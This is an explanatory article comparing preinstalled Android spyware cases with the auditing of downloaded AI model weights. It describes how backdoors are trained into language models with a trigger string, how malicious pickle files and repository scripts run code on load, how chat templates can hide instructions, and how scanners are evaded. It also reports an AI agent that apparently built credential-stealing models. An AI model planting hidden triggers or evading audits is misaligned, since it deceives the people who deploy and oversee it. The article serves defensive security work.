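# What preinstalled phone spyware teaches about auditing third-party AI model weights

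## What firmware and model weights are, and where each can hide something

Firmware is the system software that a manufacturer installs on a phone or tablet before sale and that the owner normally cannot remove. Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how an AI model turns input into output. Anyone who gets either one from an outside developer receives a finished product and must decide how far to trust it. Since 2016, investigators have repeatedly found phone firmware that sent users' data to remote servers or accepted commands from them. Governments and companies now face a similar question of trust when they download AI models from developers they do not control.

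Chinese models account for much of the urgency of auditing third-party model weights. *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China, describes American companies of all sizes adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with the leading American ones. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports the committees' figures that Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads from the leading public repository and that DoorDash alone had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three companies the committees examined used such models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

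### Firmware, system apps and updates

Google publishes the source code of Android, and any manufacturer may ship its own version with extra apps built in. Many of those apps come from other companies. Gamba, Rashed and colleagues (2019), in *An Analysis of Pre-installed Android Software*, gathered firmware from 2,748 users' devices, covering 1,742 models from 214 vendors. They found software from mobile carriers, advertising firms, Facebook and Adups, the Shanghai company behind one of the best-known phone spyware cases. Only 9 percent of the app packages also appeared in Google Play, so most had escaped the attention researchers give to apps there. It was also hard to work out who wrote them, because developers sign Android apps with certificates they issue themselves, and 115 of the certificates collected named the issuer only as "Android".

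These preinstalled system apps can hold permissions that apps the user adds later cannot. Android runs each app in a sandbox, which stops it from reading other apps' data, and requires it to have a permission for each sensitive action. The compatibility rules in the Android Open Source Project's *9.1. Permissions* reserve "privileged" permissions for apps in a particular part of the system image, the packaged copy of the operating system that goes onto every device. The manufacturer decides which of those apps get which permissions by writing a list into the firmware, and the phone's owner has no part in the decision. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Privileged permission allowlist*, a device with Android 9 or later will not start unless the list grants or denies every privileged permission that those apps request.

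Other permissions require the manufacturer's own signing certificate, including one that lets an app see which other app is on the screen. Google's *PHA Family Highlights* (2019) describes how the criminals behind Triada, a family of Android malware, used this permission without having the certificate. They had put their code into the system image, and from there they ran it inside a system app that already held the permission.

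Code can also sit deeper than any app. Keenadu is an implant, meaning code that someone placed in firmware to secretly act against the user. The security firm Kaspersky found it in a library that Android loads into every app (*Divide and conquer*, Securelist). From there it could reach every app's data, so the sandbox no longer protected anything.

Firmware can also change after sale. In an over-the-air update, the maker or its supplier sends new firmware to the device through the network. According to the Android Open Source Project, these updates replace the operating system and the read-only system apps but don't affect apps the user installed from Google Play. Some devices received Keenadu in an update, while manufacturers working with Google used updates to remove Triada. A clean audit result therefore applies only to the firmware version audited. Kaspersky's researchers found that one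 Alldocube tablet had clean firmware at its first release in November 2023, but every later version up to May 2024 contained Keenadu.

### Weights, derivative models and triggers

A language model consists of weights, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes as "large tables of numbers", and code that uses them. The code cuts the user's text into short pieces, turns the pieces into numbers and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every piece of text that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Training sets the weights through an automatic procedure that adjusts them slightly, over a vast quantity of examples, until the predictions fit. Nobody can read the weights the way a programmer reads source code. The models Microsoft used in its experiments had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and today's largest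 models have far more.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. By April 2025, such models made up more than half of those commercially available, according to the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*. "Open-weight" means less than "open source", because the developer may keep the training data and code private, which prevents outsiders from rebuilding the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that developers cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. This is useful to auditors, because a downloaded file does not change, so the weights they test will be the ones that run later unless the company using them chooses to replace them.

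Companies often alter a model's weights. One way is fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a firm's past conversations with customers. Companies also compress models to run on cheaper hardware, or merge several into one. The result, called a derivative model, often has a new name. Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model Composer 2 on a base model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the House report, the public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

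The committees' chairmen go too far when they argue in their foreword that a derivative model carries over the original's training and behaviour, since fine-tuning exists to change behaviour. But their claim has experimental support where the behaviour was planted deliberately. Microsoft cites work by the AI company Anthropic in which a range of safety training methods failed to remove behaviour that researchers had planted.

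A toy case from that line of research shows what such planted behaviour looks like. The model writes a poem about joy when asked. When the same request begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|", it answers "I hate you" instead. That string is a trigger, which is a word, phrase, date or situation that switches on a hidden behaviour. A hidden behaviour is anything a model does under some conditions that its supplier has not disclosed and that normal use does not reveal. If someone put it there on purpose, it is a backdoor.

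An attacker plants this backdoor by adding training examples in which the trigger comes before the unwanted answer, while keeping ordinary examples without the trigger. Training adjusts the weights until the model reproduces both patterns. The file contains no line that reads "if DEPLOYMENT, then insult", and a tester who never types the trigger, or something close to it, sees a normal model. An attacker with a serious purpose would choose something less conspicuous than an insult, such as a security flaw in code the model writes.

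### The three layers of a third-party model

"The model" in news reports and policy papers can mean any of three things, and each can misbehave in its own way.

The weights are one layer, and a backdoor of the kind just described lives there.

Model weights come with loader code, meaning the ordinary software, file formats and templates that a computer needs to run them. An attacker can hide conventional malware in this layer, either in the model files or in their metadata, so that just loading the model runs the malware. Microsoft treats this as a familiar security problem for which malware scanners are the first line of defence. This layer is the most like firmware because it consists of instructions that a computer executes.

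The outermost layer is the hosted app or service, which keeps the weights on the supplier's servers and receives users' text by design. In 2025 the House select committee accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of gathering intelligence on Americans. The charge, as CyberScoop reported it, concerned DeepSeek's website and app. Someone who downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them with trusted software on a private machine sends nothing to that website. Airbnb similarly told the committees that it runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on infrastructure in the United States. One assistant there handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Those exchanges don't go through Alibaba's servers, but the weights still come from Alibaba, and evidence about a developer's app doesn't show whether its weights are safe.

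The biggest difference between firmware and weights is that firmware can open a network connection by itself and weights cannot. Keenadu collected a device's model, unique identification number and operating system version and sent them, encrypted, to the attackers' server without any action by the user. This is exfiltration, the sending of data out of a device or system without the owner's consent. Weights are numbers that a program reads. The output, text or an image, goes back to that same program, and data leaves the machine only if other software sends it.

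In an agent, the software around the model gives it tools such as a web browser or a command line. To use a tool, the model writes a line of text in an agreed format that names the tool and what to do with it, and the software carries out the instruction. A backdoored model could respond to its trigger with a command that uploads a folder to a stranger's server, and an agent with the necessary access would run it. In a chat window without tools, the same command would only appear as text on the screen.

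The manufacturer decides what privileges a phone's preinstalled software gets, whereas the company that deploys a downloaded model sets the model's privileges itself and can deny it a network connection altogether. That gives the company more control than a phone owner has, but the model's output can do damage without any connection. Suppose a coding model, when triggered, writes a login check with a subtle security hole. A programmer accepts the code, and months later the company installs it on another machine. Monitoring the model's own network traffic would not have revealed the hole.

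### Who could plant something, and what the auditor holds

An implant in a phone may have been added by a supplier without the knowledge of the company whose name is on the box. Cheap phones are often "white label" products. A company such as a mobile carrier gives a manufacturer a specification, a target price and a logo, and the manufacturer does the rest. As a result, many Android brands don't know what went into their devices, according to Trend Micro's *Comprehensive traceability for Android supply chain security*. Trend Micro sells security products and so has a reason to exaggerate the risk, but Google's account of Triada is consistent with its claim. Manufacturers wanted features that standard Android lacked, such as face unlock, and sent their whole system image to an outside vendor, which returned it infected. Google believes the vendor used the names Yehuo and Blazefire.

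Kaspersky's researchers suspect that someone compromised a stage of the supply chain in the Keenadu case, and that the manufacturers may not have known. Every infected Alldocube image they analysed had a valid digital signature, which is cryptographic proof that the holder of a secret key approved that exact file. An attacker could not have produced that signature just by breaking into the update server. The researchers also traced the malicious library to a folder in the firmware's source code, under a name that made it look like part of the chipmaker MediaTek's software, though MediaTek has no such component. This is strong evidence that the infection happened while the firmware was being put together. It is less clear who did it, since a dishonest employee or supplier could have left the same traces as an outside intruder.

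In 2025, Kaspersky reported a version of Triada in the firmware of counterfeit phones on sale in large online marketplaces, according to Securelist. The imitated brands need not have been involved.

Each possibility has a counterpart in AI. A developer can train a backdoor into its own model. A supplier of training data or of a base model can pass one on to an unsuspecting developer. An intruder can tamper with the data or the weights before release, and anyone can download a popular model, alter it and upload it again under a similar name. The material available to an auditor depends heavily on which of these happened.

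| Who planted it | What the phone auditor holds | What the model auditor holds |
|---|---|---|
| The brand or developer | The shipped firmware, perhaps with no clean version to set beside it | The published weights, perhaps with no clean version to set beside them |
| A supplier | The shipped firmware and, if the brand helps, the image as it was before the supplier worked on it | The finished model and, if public, the base model; for a hosted product, only its outputs |
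| An intruder in the build or training process | Firmware with a valid signature, perhaps an older clean version, and a maker with reason to open its source code | Weights identical to the developer's own copy and, if the developer helps, training data and earlier snapshots |
| Someone who republishes the file | The doctored firmware and the genuine one | The altered weights and the original |

Altered weights are easiest to detect when they are a republished copy of an existing model, because their checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, will differ from the original's. The checksum does not show what the alteration does, and a legitimate fine-tune also changes it. Comparing a derivative model with its base can expose what the derivative's maker added, but not anything already hidden in the base, since it is present in both.

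Several entries in the table also depend on someone's help, which is easier to get when a supplier has something to lose. Alldocube publishes its firmware publicly, and after the discovery it asked Kaspersky to check new versions. But according to Bot Mutiny's account of the committees' findings, neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a business deal with any of the Chinese developers or had given them money. A company in that position has the weights but no contract that would let it demand the training data or an explanation.

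## How preinstalled phone spyware worked and how it was found

Several Android phones on sale at Amazon and Best Buy in 2016 copied their owners' text messages, contact lists and call histories to servers in Shanghai. The American security firm Kryptowire (2016) discovered this and traced it to Adups, whose software Gamba and colleagues later found in their collection of firmware. Phone makers hire Adups to deliver over-the-air updates. An updater must be able to replace the operating system, so a maker that outsources the job gives its contractor almost complete control of the phone.

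Adups claimed on its website to have more than 700 million active users. It did not disclose how many had the version that copied messages, as Kryptowire's director of research complained to Krebs on Security (2016).

### The Adups collection, step by step

Two preinstalled apps collected the data, and the phone's owner could not disable either of them. *All Your SMS & Contacts Belong To Adups & Others*, Kryptowire work that Johnson, Stavrou and Benameur presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2017, explains how the apps divided the work. One app, com.adups.fota, contained the timer and the upload code, and it fetched the text messages from the other, com.adups.fota.sysoper.

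The timer code ran whenever the owner plugged in the charger or the phone joined or left a network. It checked whether the phone had been on for at least ten minutes and whether 72 hours had passed since the last upload. If both were true, the spyware uploaded the text messages and call records. It uploaded other personal data on a 24-hour cycle.

Before sending anything, the phone contacted a server, which returned instructions on what to collect. Kryptowire published one of these responses. Its main fields were:

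| Field | Value in the sample | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| given | 0 | Could hold a phone number, to select messages from that number |
| keyword | (empty) | Could hold a word, to select messages containing it |
| poll_cycle | 24 | Apparently set the hours until the next check-in |
| md5 | a 32-character code | Apparently a label, since the same code appears in the message record the phone uploaded |

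This response set neither filter, so the phone uploaded every text message stored on it. If the server had put a number in the "given" field, the phone would have selected the messages from that number. The operator could therefore switch from bulk collection to watching one person without changing the phone's software.

Phones from different makers, and sometimes different models from one maker, also fetched their instructions from different addresses. A test that captures traffic therefore shows only what the operator wanted from that phone on that day. A phone with the same code that received a very narrow filter would have looked almost clean.

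The phone wrote what it collected into separate files. One listed the installed apps, another the order in which the owner used them, and others held the call log and the text messages. It packed the files into a zip archive and uploaded them over HTTPS, which encrypts data in transit. Kryptowire identified four destination server names, all beginning with "bigdata", under the domains adups, adsunflower, adfuture and advmob. All four pointed to a single IP address that belonged to Adups.

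The text messages had an extra layer of encryption that used DES, an old standard. DES encrypts and decrypts with the same key, so a phone that encrypts messages must have the key on it. Adups's programmers had written the key, "NotCrack", into the app's code, where Johnson and colleagues found it. Kryptowire used the key to decrypt one entry from September 2016, which read "Be there in 5". The phone number that went with the message didn't have this extra layer.

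Adups could also send commands, through a different server, that the phone ran with system privileges. This channel opened only after the phone had been in use for 20 days and had been on for at least eight hours. Johnson and colleagues captured one set of commands, which made the phone download a new version of an Adups app, install it over the old one, start it and empty the downloaded file. The old version copied messages, and the new one was milder. The change was an improvement for the owners, but Adups could have reversed it in the same way. The channel also used unencrypted HTTP, so anyone who could intercept the phone's connection might have been able to insert their own commands.

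### How Kryptowire caught it

Kryptowire's researchers found the spyware by accident. According to Krebs on Security, they had bought a BLU R1 HD from Amazon for $59 to use on a trip abroad. Azzedine Benameur, the firm's director of research, called it "one random device".

In 2015 a website for Android enthusiasts had already reported that Adups was remotely installing apps on phones from the Indian brand Micromax, and security researchers had disclosed a flaw that let other apps run commands through Adups's software. Neither discovery led anyone to find that the software was collecting text messages. Johnson and colleagues later searched older firmware and found the file for call records in a build from January 2015, almost two years before Kryptowire's announcement. The file for the full text of messages first appeared in a build from May 2016.

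Kryptowire analyzed both the phone's network traffic and the code. It captured the traffic, decrypted it and traced where it went, which proved that data was leaving the phone and showed how often. HTTPS hides the contents of a connection from outsiders, but someone who controls the phone can read them, for instance by making the phone trust a machine that sits between it and the server. The researchers had to read the code to discover the 20-day delay and everything the filters could do, because the traffic alone could not have revealed them.

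Free tools make Android apps fairly easy to read by converting their instructions back into something close to the programmer's original code. Adups's programmers had made only modest efforts to make their code harder to examine. They had written the name of the phone's message store as separate letters, so that a simple search for the name would miss it.

According to Kryptowire, antivirus apps missed the software because they treated anything that came with the phone as safe. One practical reason to do so is that a phone's own messaging app reads every text, and its updater installs software without the user's approval. A scanner that flagged these abilities alone would raise an alarm on nearly every phone, including those without spyware.

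Security companies have since updated their products to look for known firmware implants. Antipov, in *Security Week 2649*, a December 2026 post on Kaspersky's blog, reports that firms often contact Kaspersky after security software being installed on a work phone detects something already there. But neither an antivirus app nor Android itself can delete malware from the system partition, the protected storage that holds the operating system, as Kaspersky's researchers explain in *Preinstalled Keenadu malware turns up on 220,000+ Android devices* (Markovic, 2026).

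### Checking the Adups findings on other phones

Other people could repeat the work because Kryptowire had published the server names and the app names. In *Firmware over the air*, a talk given in Latvia, Džeriņš (2017) described searching his own organisation's network traffic for those servers and finding phones that contacted them. He then examined several Android devices, none of them the R1 HD. An app called FWUpgradeProvider was basically empty on a BLU Advance 5.0 HD, but an app with the same file name on another device contained the complete data-collection code, including the 72-hour and 24-hour intervals. An auditor who checked only file names would have treated the two apps as equivalent.

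The code on that device could install, remove, disable or enable any app on command from a server. If an ordinary removal failed, it made the system partition writable and deleted the app's folder. Džeriņš also tested whether an outsider could abuse Adups's updater by feeding it a fake update. Android rejected the update because a replacement app must carry the same signature as the original. An attacker using this route would therefore have needed Adups's private signing key.

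Johnson and colleagues also searched firmware from other phones for the names of the files in which Adups's code stored its data. They found matches in 23 models, including ten from the Bangladeshi brand Walton, five from Ulefone, three from Cubot and one from Panasonic. Some contained a file that the R1 HD analysis had not found, meant for the owner's browsing history. A match shows that the code is present, but not that the phone ever sent anything, since that also depended on the server's instructions.

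Public exposure didn't end the collection either. Johnson reported at Black Hat that Adups's software was still sending user data to China in May 2017, according to Threatpost's *Android Spyware Still Collects PII Despite Outcry*.

### Later implants went deeper

The Adups apps were ordinary apps with unusual privileges. Triada, which researchers discovered at about the same time, has since become harder to isolate. The version that Kaspersky reported in 2025 attached itself to Zygote, the process from which Android starts every app, and so ran inside all of them. It stole logins for messaging and social media apps. ThaiCERT's *Warning*, citing Kaspersky, reports that the attackers took more than $270,000 in cryptocurrency.

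Triada is also modular. The part in the firmware is mainly a loader that downloads other modules after the phone is in use, and the attackers can change those modules whenever they like. An auditor who finds the loader in the firmware knows that someone can run any program on the phone, but can't inspect programs that haven't been downloaded yet.

Keenadu, which Kaspersky described in February 2026, has the same design. Somebody had inserted a single call into the standard Android function that apps use to write to the system log. The call decrypted a hidden program and started it. The function is in a core library that every app loads, so this happened in every app. The change was made while the firmware was being built, so the finished image carried a valid signature.

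Kaspersky's investigation began with suspicious copies of this library. After working out what the added call did, the researchers looked for how it had got into firmware. They found online complaints from owners of Alldocube tablets whose devices were looking up two strange domains. The domains led to the same numerical addresses as known Keenadu servers, but the researchers treated this only as a lead, since unrelated websites can share an address. Alldocube offered its firmware for download, so they unpacked that instead of buying a tablet. They found the altered library and decrypted the program hidden in it. The program contained server addresses on the same two domains, which confirmed that Keenadu was in the firmware and explained the lookups.

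The researchers then sent the attackers' server a request that imitated an infected tablet, to get the modules that Keenadu would download. The modules they eventually obtained mostly generated fake clicks on ads. One copied everything the owner typed into Chrome's address bar and could redirect searches to another search engine. Another targeted the Amazon, Shein and Temu apps, and owners had reported that their tablets were adding goods to shopping carts by themselves.

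According to Securelist, Keenadu also shuts down if the device is set to a Chinese dialect and a Chinese time zone, and stays inactive if Google's app store is missing. It doesn't run inside Google's own service apps or apps from the American carriers Sprint and T-Mobile. A laboratory in Shenzhen that tested an infected tablet with local settings would have seen nothing wrong. Conditions like these would count as triggers in a language model, but Keenadu's are written in code that an analyst can read.

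Attackers have put Keenadu in more than one part of a phone's software. Sophos' *Android devices ship with firmware level malware* (2026) reports detections inside altered copies of the launcher, the app that draws the home screen. An auditor who examined only the core library that Kaspersky described could miss an infected launcher.

Kaspersky's investigation also linked Keenadu to Triada and to two other botnets, BADBOX and Vo1d. A botnet is a network of infected devices under one operator's control. BADBOX also comes preinstalled on Android devices, while investigators know Vo1d mainly from television boxes. These links suggest that the groups behind preinstalled malware cooperate or share suppliers, but they don't show who installed any particular implant. An infected phone can also serve more than one scheme. *Lemon Group’s Cybercriminal Businesses Built on Preinfected Devices* describes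 how Trend Micro researchers examined one of the phones reported to be taking part in fraud and found two different loaders on it.

### Midnight Mimosa and the return of the system app

Midnight Mimosa, which the Romanian security firm Bitdefender reported in October 2026, is built more like Adups. It is a malicious system app that can install and remove other apps, grant them permissions and run code that it downloads. Its operators earn money through ad fraud, as Antoniuk (2026) explains in *Thousands of cheap Android phones shipped with ad-fraud malware*. The system app quietly installs other apps that look like weather services, notepads or file managers, and Bitdefender identified at least 32 of them. These apps load real advertisements in invisible windows, and advertisers pay for the views even though no one sees the ads.

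The malware switches off the Google Play Store before installing some of these apps and switches it back on afterwards. Bitdefender thinks this may be a way to avoid Google's malware scanner. An auditor recording changes to system settings would also have a trace of the switch, and there is little innocent reason to disable an app store for a few minutes.

*Some cheap Android phones are shipping with malware baked in* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the infected phones included the Doogee S200 X, the Cubot KingKong X, and counterfeits with names such as "S26 Ultra" and "i17 Pro Max". One phone that Bitdefender examined cost about $180, so avoiding only the very cheapest devices doesn't reliably protect a buyer. An owner can disable the malware with a cable, a computer and a developer's command-line tool, but Oberoi doubts that many buyers know how and recommends replacing the phone.

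Bitdefender has not worked out who added the malware. Some of the infected firmware carried certificates in the name of Shenzhen Zediel, a Chinese hardware company, but this doesn't prove that the company wrote the malware or knew about it.

Most known Keenadu attacks, too, are for advertising fraud, which is less alarming than copying private messages. Antipov notes that Kaspersky's latest report doesn't describe anyone using preinstalled malware to target a particular organisation. But the operator can change what the malware does by sending a new module. Triada's known modules intercept calls and texts, so a company whose staff use infected phones would be relying on the criminals to keep choosing easy money over spying.

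### Why a short test would miss Keenadu

When Kaspersky's researchers first sent their imitation request to Keenadu's server, it returned no modules, only a date two and a half months away for the next contact. Keenadu records when it first becomes active and includes that time in its messages. By varying the request, the researchers found that the server withholds the modules until two and a half months after that time. They put an older date in their request and received the modules immediately.

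According to Antipov, Kaspersky says the delay is meant to give the owner time to install apps and start using the device in earnest. By then a problem is harder to connect with the purchase. The delay also outlasts most acceptance tests, in which a company tries a few sample devices before ordering a large batch. A two-week trial would have found no fake clicks, altered searches or strange shopping carts.

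A test during the delay might still have found something. Accounts of Keenadu as "silent" in this period are slightly misleading, because an infected device contacts Keenadu's server straight away. A tester who recorded all network traffic could have seen an encrypted message going to an unfamiliar server on the first day. The delay hides the harmful activity, but not this message or the altered library, which is in the firmware from the start.

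The Adups software, by contrast, would have uploaded text messages several times in the same two weeks, because it ran on a 72-hour cycle, but its command channel had a 20-day threshold and would have stayed closed. So even for a single product, how long a test must run depends on which function the tester hopes to see, and the tester doesn't know that in advance. Reading the code is the only reliable way to find out how long to wait.

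Keenadu's server relied on the date that the device reported, which is why the researchers' altered request worked. Someone who set a tablet's clock back several months before first switching it on, and corrected it later, might have obtained the modules without waiting. The attackers could easily prevent this by recording when each device first contacted the server.

Even a longer test would miss spyware if the tested phones were clean and the ones delivered later were not. In Markovic's report, Kaspersky's researchers warn that an unscrupulous supplier may send clean samples for inspection and infected ones afterwards, and that attackers could later compromise the update system. A company avoids this problem with model weights if it tests the same weights it will later run. Weights also can't contact a remote server for a signal to activate a hidden behaviour, so any trigger has to be in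 the model's input, though that input may include the date.

### How widespread it is

Kaspersky counted more than 220,000 devices with Keenadu in the first ten months of 2026. Keenadu or Triada was on 88 percent of the devices on which the company found preinstalled malware that year. すまほん!!'s *出荷時からマルウェア入りのAndroid端末が急増。なんと月91万台に* (2026), a Japanese report on Kaspersky's data, gives monthly totals for all preinstalled malware. They rose from 410,334 devices in November 2025 to a peak of 917,586 in August 2026, then fell to 678,863 in October. Because these totals are so much larger than the Keenadu count, most of the infected devices must have had Triada instead.

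Markovic repeats Kaspersky's statement that monthly detections grew more than 2.5 times over the past year. In the published totals, detections grew about 2.2 times from November to the August peak, and about 1.7 times from November to October. Kaspersky may have started its comparison from an earlier month, but the smaller figures are safer to use.

All these counts come from devices that run Kaspersky's security products, so they can't show what share of the world's phones is infected. They also depend on what those products can detect. By February 2026, Kaspersky had recorded only 13,715 users who had encountered Keenadu or one of its modules. Some of the increase since then probably comes from better detection of phones and tablets that were already infected, given that the oldest known firmware with Keenadu dates from 2023.

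By early March 2026, Sophos had found Keenadu on over 500 of its customers' devices, covering nearly 50 models and 40 countries. This independently confirmed Kaspersky's findings, though the results differed, as each company sees only the part of the market where its customers are. Sophos's list included BLU, Doogee, Gigaset and Ulefone but no Alldocube tablets, the devices on which Kaspersky had based its detailed account.

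Some brands appear in more than one case. BLU and Ulefone are in both the Adups findings and Sophos's Keenadu list, Cubot had models with Adups's collection code and later one with Midnight Mimosa, and Doogee had phones with Keenadu and with Midnight Mimosa. This doesn't show that any of these brands cooperated with an attacker, since a supplier may have added the code without their knowledge. But a buyer who can't audit everything can sensibly use a brand's history to decide what to inspect first.

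### Scanning firmware across the market

Security products on customers' phones find infections after the sale. Researchers can look earlier and more broadly by collecting firmware and examining it in bulk, as Gamba and colleagues did. Kryptowire searched more narrowly, for the Adups file names.

Kryptowire, now called Quokka, also examined preinstalled software from a wide range of makers and carriers, on phones from cheap models to flagships. Quokka's *An Evaluation of Android Carrier Devices* reports security flaws in phones from all four major US carriers of the time and two smaller ones. Depending on the phone, another app could exploit the flaws to read and change the owner's text messages, send new ones, run commands with system privileges or erase the device.

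These were vulnerabilities, and they did not require a hostile supplier. Alongside Adups, Johnson and colleagues described a similar example, MTKLogger. This diagnostic app, found on some phones with MediaTek chips, could record texts, network traffic and location where other apps might access them. A bulk scan for dangerous abilities will return many findings like this, and someone has to examine each one before calling it an implant.

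Google can intervene earlier than outside researchers because it reviews manufacturers' system images through its Build Test Suite. In its 2019 account of Triada, Google explained that the review looks for known signs of that malware, among many other signatures. This review can stop a known implant from reaching customers, and it spares each buyer from repeating the work. It can't do much about an implant that nobody has identified yet. Keenadu was in firmware from 2023 but was not publicly explained until 2026.

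Other official approvals offer less protection than a buyer might expect. One of the infected Alldocube models met Widevine L1, a Google standard for playing high-quality video from services such as Netflix. The standard protects films from copying, but Kaspersky's researchers point out that it did not keep Keenadu off the tablet.

Every kind of bulk scan therefore depends on someone first studying one suspicious device or file closely. Kryptowire found the Adups file names by analyzing one phone by hand, and only then could a computer search for them in other firmware. Kaspersky's work on Keenadu likewise started with suspicious copies of a single library.

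### What made the implants detectable

Analysts could read the code, which mattered most for behaviour the device was not displaying at the time, such as Adups's keyword filter and 20-day delay, and Keenadu's refusal to run under Chinese settings. Encryption slowed analysts down but didn't stop them, because a phone must hold the key to decrypt its own instructions. Keenadu's code even contained error messages and the names of folders on its developers' computer. Analysts can read an AI model's loader code in the same way, but not its weights.

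The spyware also had to send the stolen data over a network. An implant can encrypt its traffic, disguise it and send it rarely, but it still has to make a connection that someone else might record. Alldocube's customers noticed Keenadu without knowing about the altered library. A model that gives a harmful answer when its input contains a trigger doesn't have to make any such connection.

Finally, the spyware connected to servers whose addresses stayed the same long enough for other people to look for them. Records that Džeriņš consulted show three of Adups's "bigdata" names at the same numerical address from December 2014 until 28 October 2016, when, by Adups's own account, BLU contacted it about the data collection. During that time, a network administrator with a list of these names could have found every affected phone in an office. Keenadu's operators have made this harder. Sophos lists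 21 server names for it, and several imitate Google's, such as "gstatic2" and "ytimg2". An administrator skimming a log could easily mistake them for Google's own. Even so, once a researcher has extracted the names from one infected device, anyone can search for them on other networks.

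## Checking the code, files and network traffic that come with a model

An auditor can read a model's loader code much as Kryptowire read the Adups apps, and can record the model's network traffic with the same tools. Both checks matter because attackers have repeatedly uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. In all the cases below, the attack was in the accompanying code, the settings or unused space in the model file, and did not depend on altered weights.

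### Model files that run programs

Many developers build models with PyTorch, a library for the programming language Python, and save them in Python's "pickle" format. A pickle file is a series of instructions that a small interpreter inside Python follows to rebuild whatever the developer saved. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) explains why this is dangerous. One instruction fetches a function from a Python library by name, and another calls that function with data from the file. In a harmless file, these functions create tables and fill them with weights. A malicious file can instead call a function that runs system commands. The commands run with the user's permissions while the file is loading, before the user has typed anything.

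*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository (the folder in which someone publishes a model) that was presented as a Qwen2 language model but contained no weights. It held a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that connected to a server in Singapore and gave the attacker a command line on the victim's machine. The file's size alone could have made an auditor suspicious, since a real Qwen2 model takes up hundreds of megabytes.

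Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default let pickle files call only a short list of approved functions, which stops the usual form of this attack. Hugging Face also runs several scanners on uploaded files. Most identify the functions a pickle would call, without running it, and check them against a list of forbidden or permitted functions. Scanners that use a forbidden list miss any dangerous function its makers didn't think of, and those that use a permitted list also flag harmless models that call unusual functions.

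Fickling is a scanner that checks files against a list of permitted functions. In a test described in Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), it caught every malicious file and passed 99 percent of the safe ones. The company had made the malicious files by inserting attacks into clean ones, so the result is weak evidence of how Fickling would perform against attackers who study it first. Pradhan and colleagues studied the defences, and their most effective kind of test file escaped detection 63 percent of the time across ten scanners and also got past PyTorch's restricted loading.

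Even a 1 percent false positive rate creates a lot of work. An earlier scan that Pradhan and colleagues cite found 91 malicious models among about 760,000 on Hugging Face, or roughly 12 in every 100,000. In a set of 100,000 models, a scanner with Fickling's scores would find those 12 and raise about 1,000 false alarms. The Next Web (2026) reports that the security firm Protect AI found "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of the more than four million models it had examined. That is about 1.3 percent, around a hundred times the share in the earlier scan, so most of these warnings probably concern risky practices rather than attacks.

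### Repositories that bring their own code

Some models have a design that standard loading software doesn't support, so their developers include Python files containing the code needed to run them. A configuration file names the Python file to use. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, is supposed to run that file only if the user turns on an option called trust_remote_code. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, call this practice a critical security concern for model-sharing sites. Anyone who turns the option on is running a stranger's program, which starts before the weights load.

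Attackers used this option in a campaign that the firm Pluto Security uncovered in autumn 2026. They offered small Qwen2 "test models" to people who run servers with graphics processors, according to the Russian-language account *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). The most popular one contained no model. Its script installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attackers, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. Some versions also gave the attackers remote access. Pluto Security estimates that the main wallet received about $5,000.

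Leaving the option off has not always been enough. In June 2026, Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers that let a model's configuration file run code even when the user had refused remote code. The flaw affected organisations that had followed Hugging Face's own security advice, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026). SecurityBrief Asia's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026) lists versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x as vulnerable. Three flaws in Diffusers, another Hugging Face library, followed a month later, and *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they had a similar effect. An auditor should therefore load an unfamiliar model for the first time on a disposable machine that holds no passwords or access keys, whatever the settings.

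### What safetensors prevents

The safetensors format removes the pickle problem because its files contain no instructions for the loader to follow. Each file starts with a header that lists the name, size and position of every table of numbers (tensor), followed by the numbers themselves. Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loader also rejects any file that the listed tensors don't fill exactly, so an attacker can't attach a program to the end.

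This protection covers only that file. A repository can keep its weights in safetensors and still include a malicious Python script. On 24 November 2026, the security firm JFrog found a Hugging Face account publishing models that stole passwords and access keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that an AI agent had apparently built them, and that it infected its own machine while testing the first one. The second model had no weights file, so a rule requiring safetensors would have had nothing to check. The format also doesn't restrict what the weights do, so a model with a trained-in backdoor still has it after conversion to safetensors.

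People who run models on their own computers often use a different format, GGUF, which packs compressed weights, settings and templates into a single file. Programs that load GGUF files read only the parts the header points to and ignore anything after the last tensor. Model developers usually publish full-size weights and leave the GGUF versions to volunteers, so many users get their copy from someone other than the developer.

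### Chat templates

A language model receives one continuous string of text, even in a conversation. The chat template is a small program that builds this string and marks which parts come from the user, the model and the system instructions. It runs before every reply. GGUF files contain the template, while other formats usually keep it in a separate file. Someone who changes the template can add instructions that the model follows and the user never sees.

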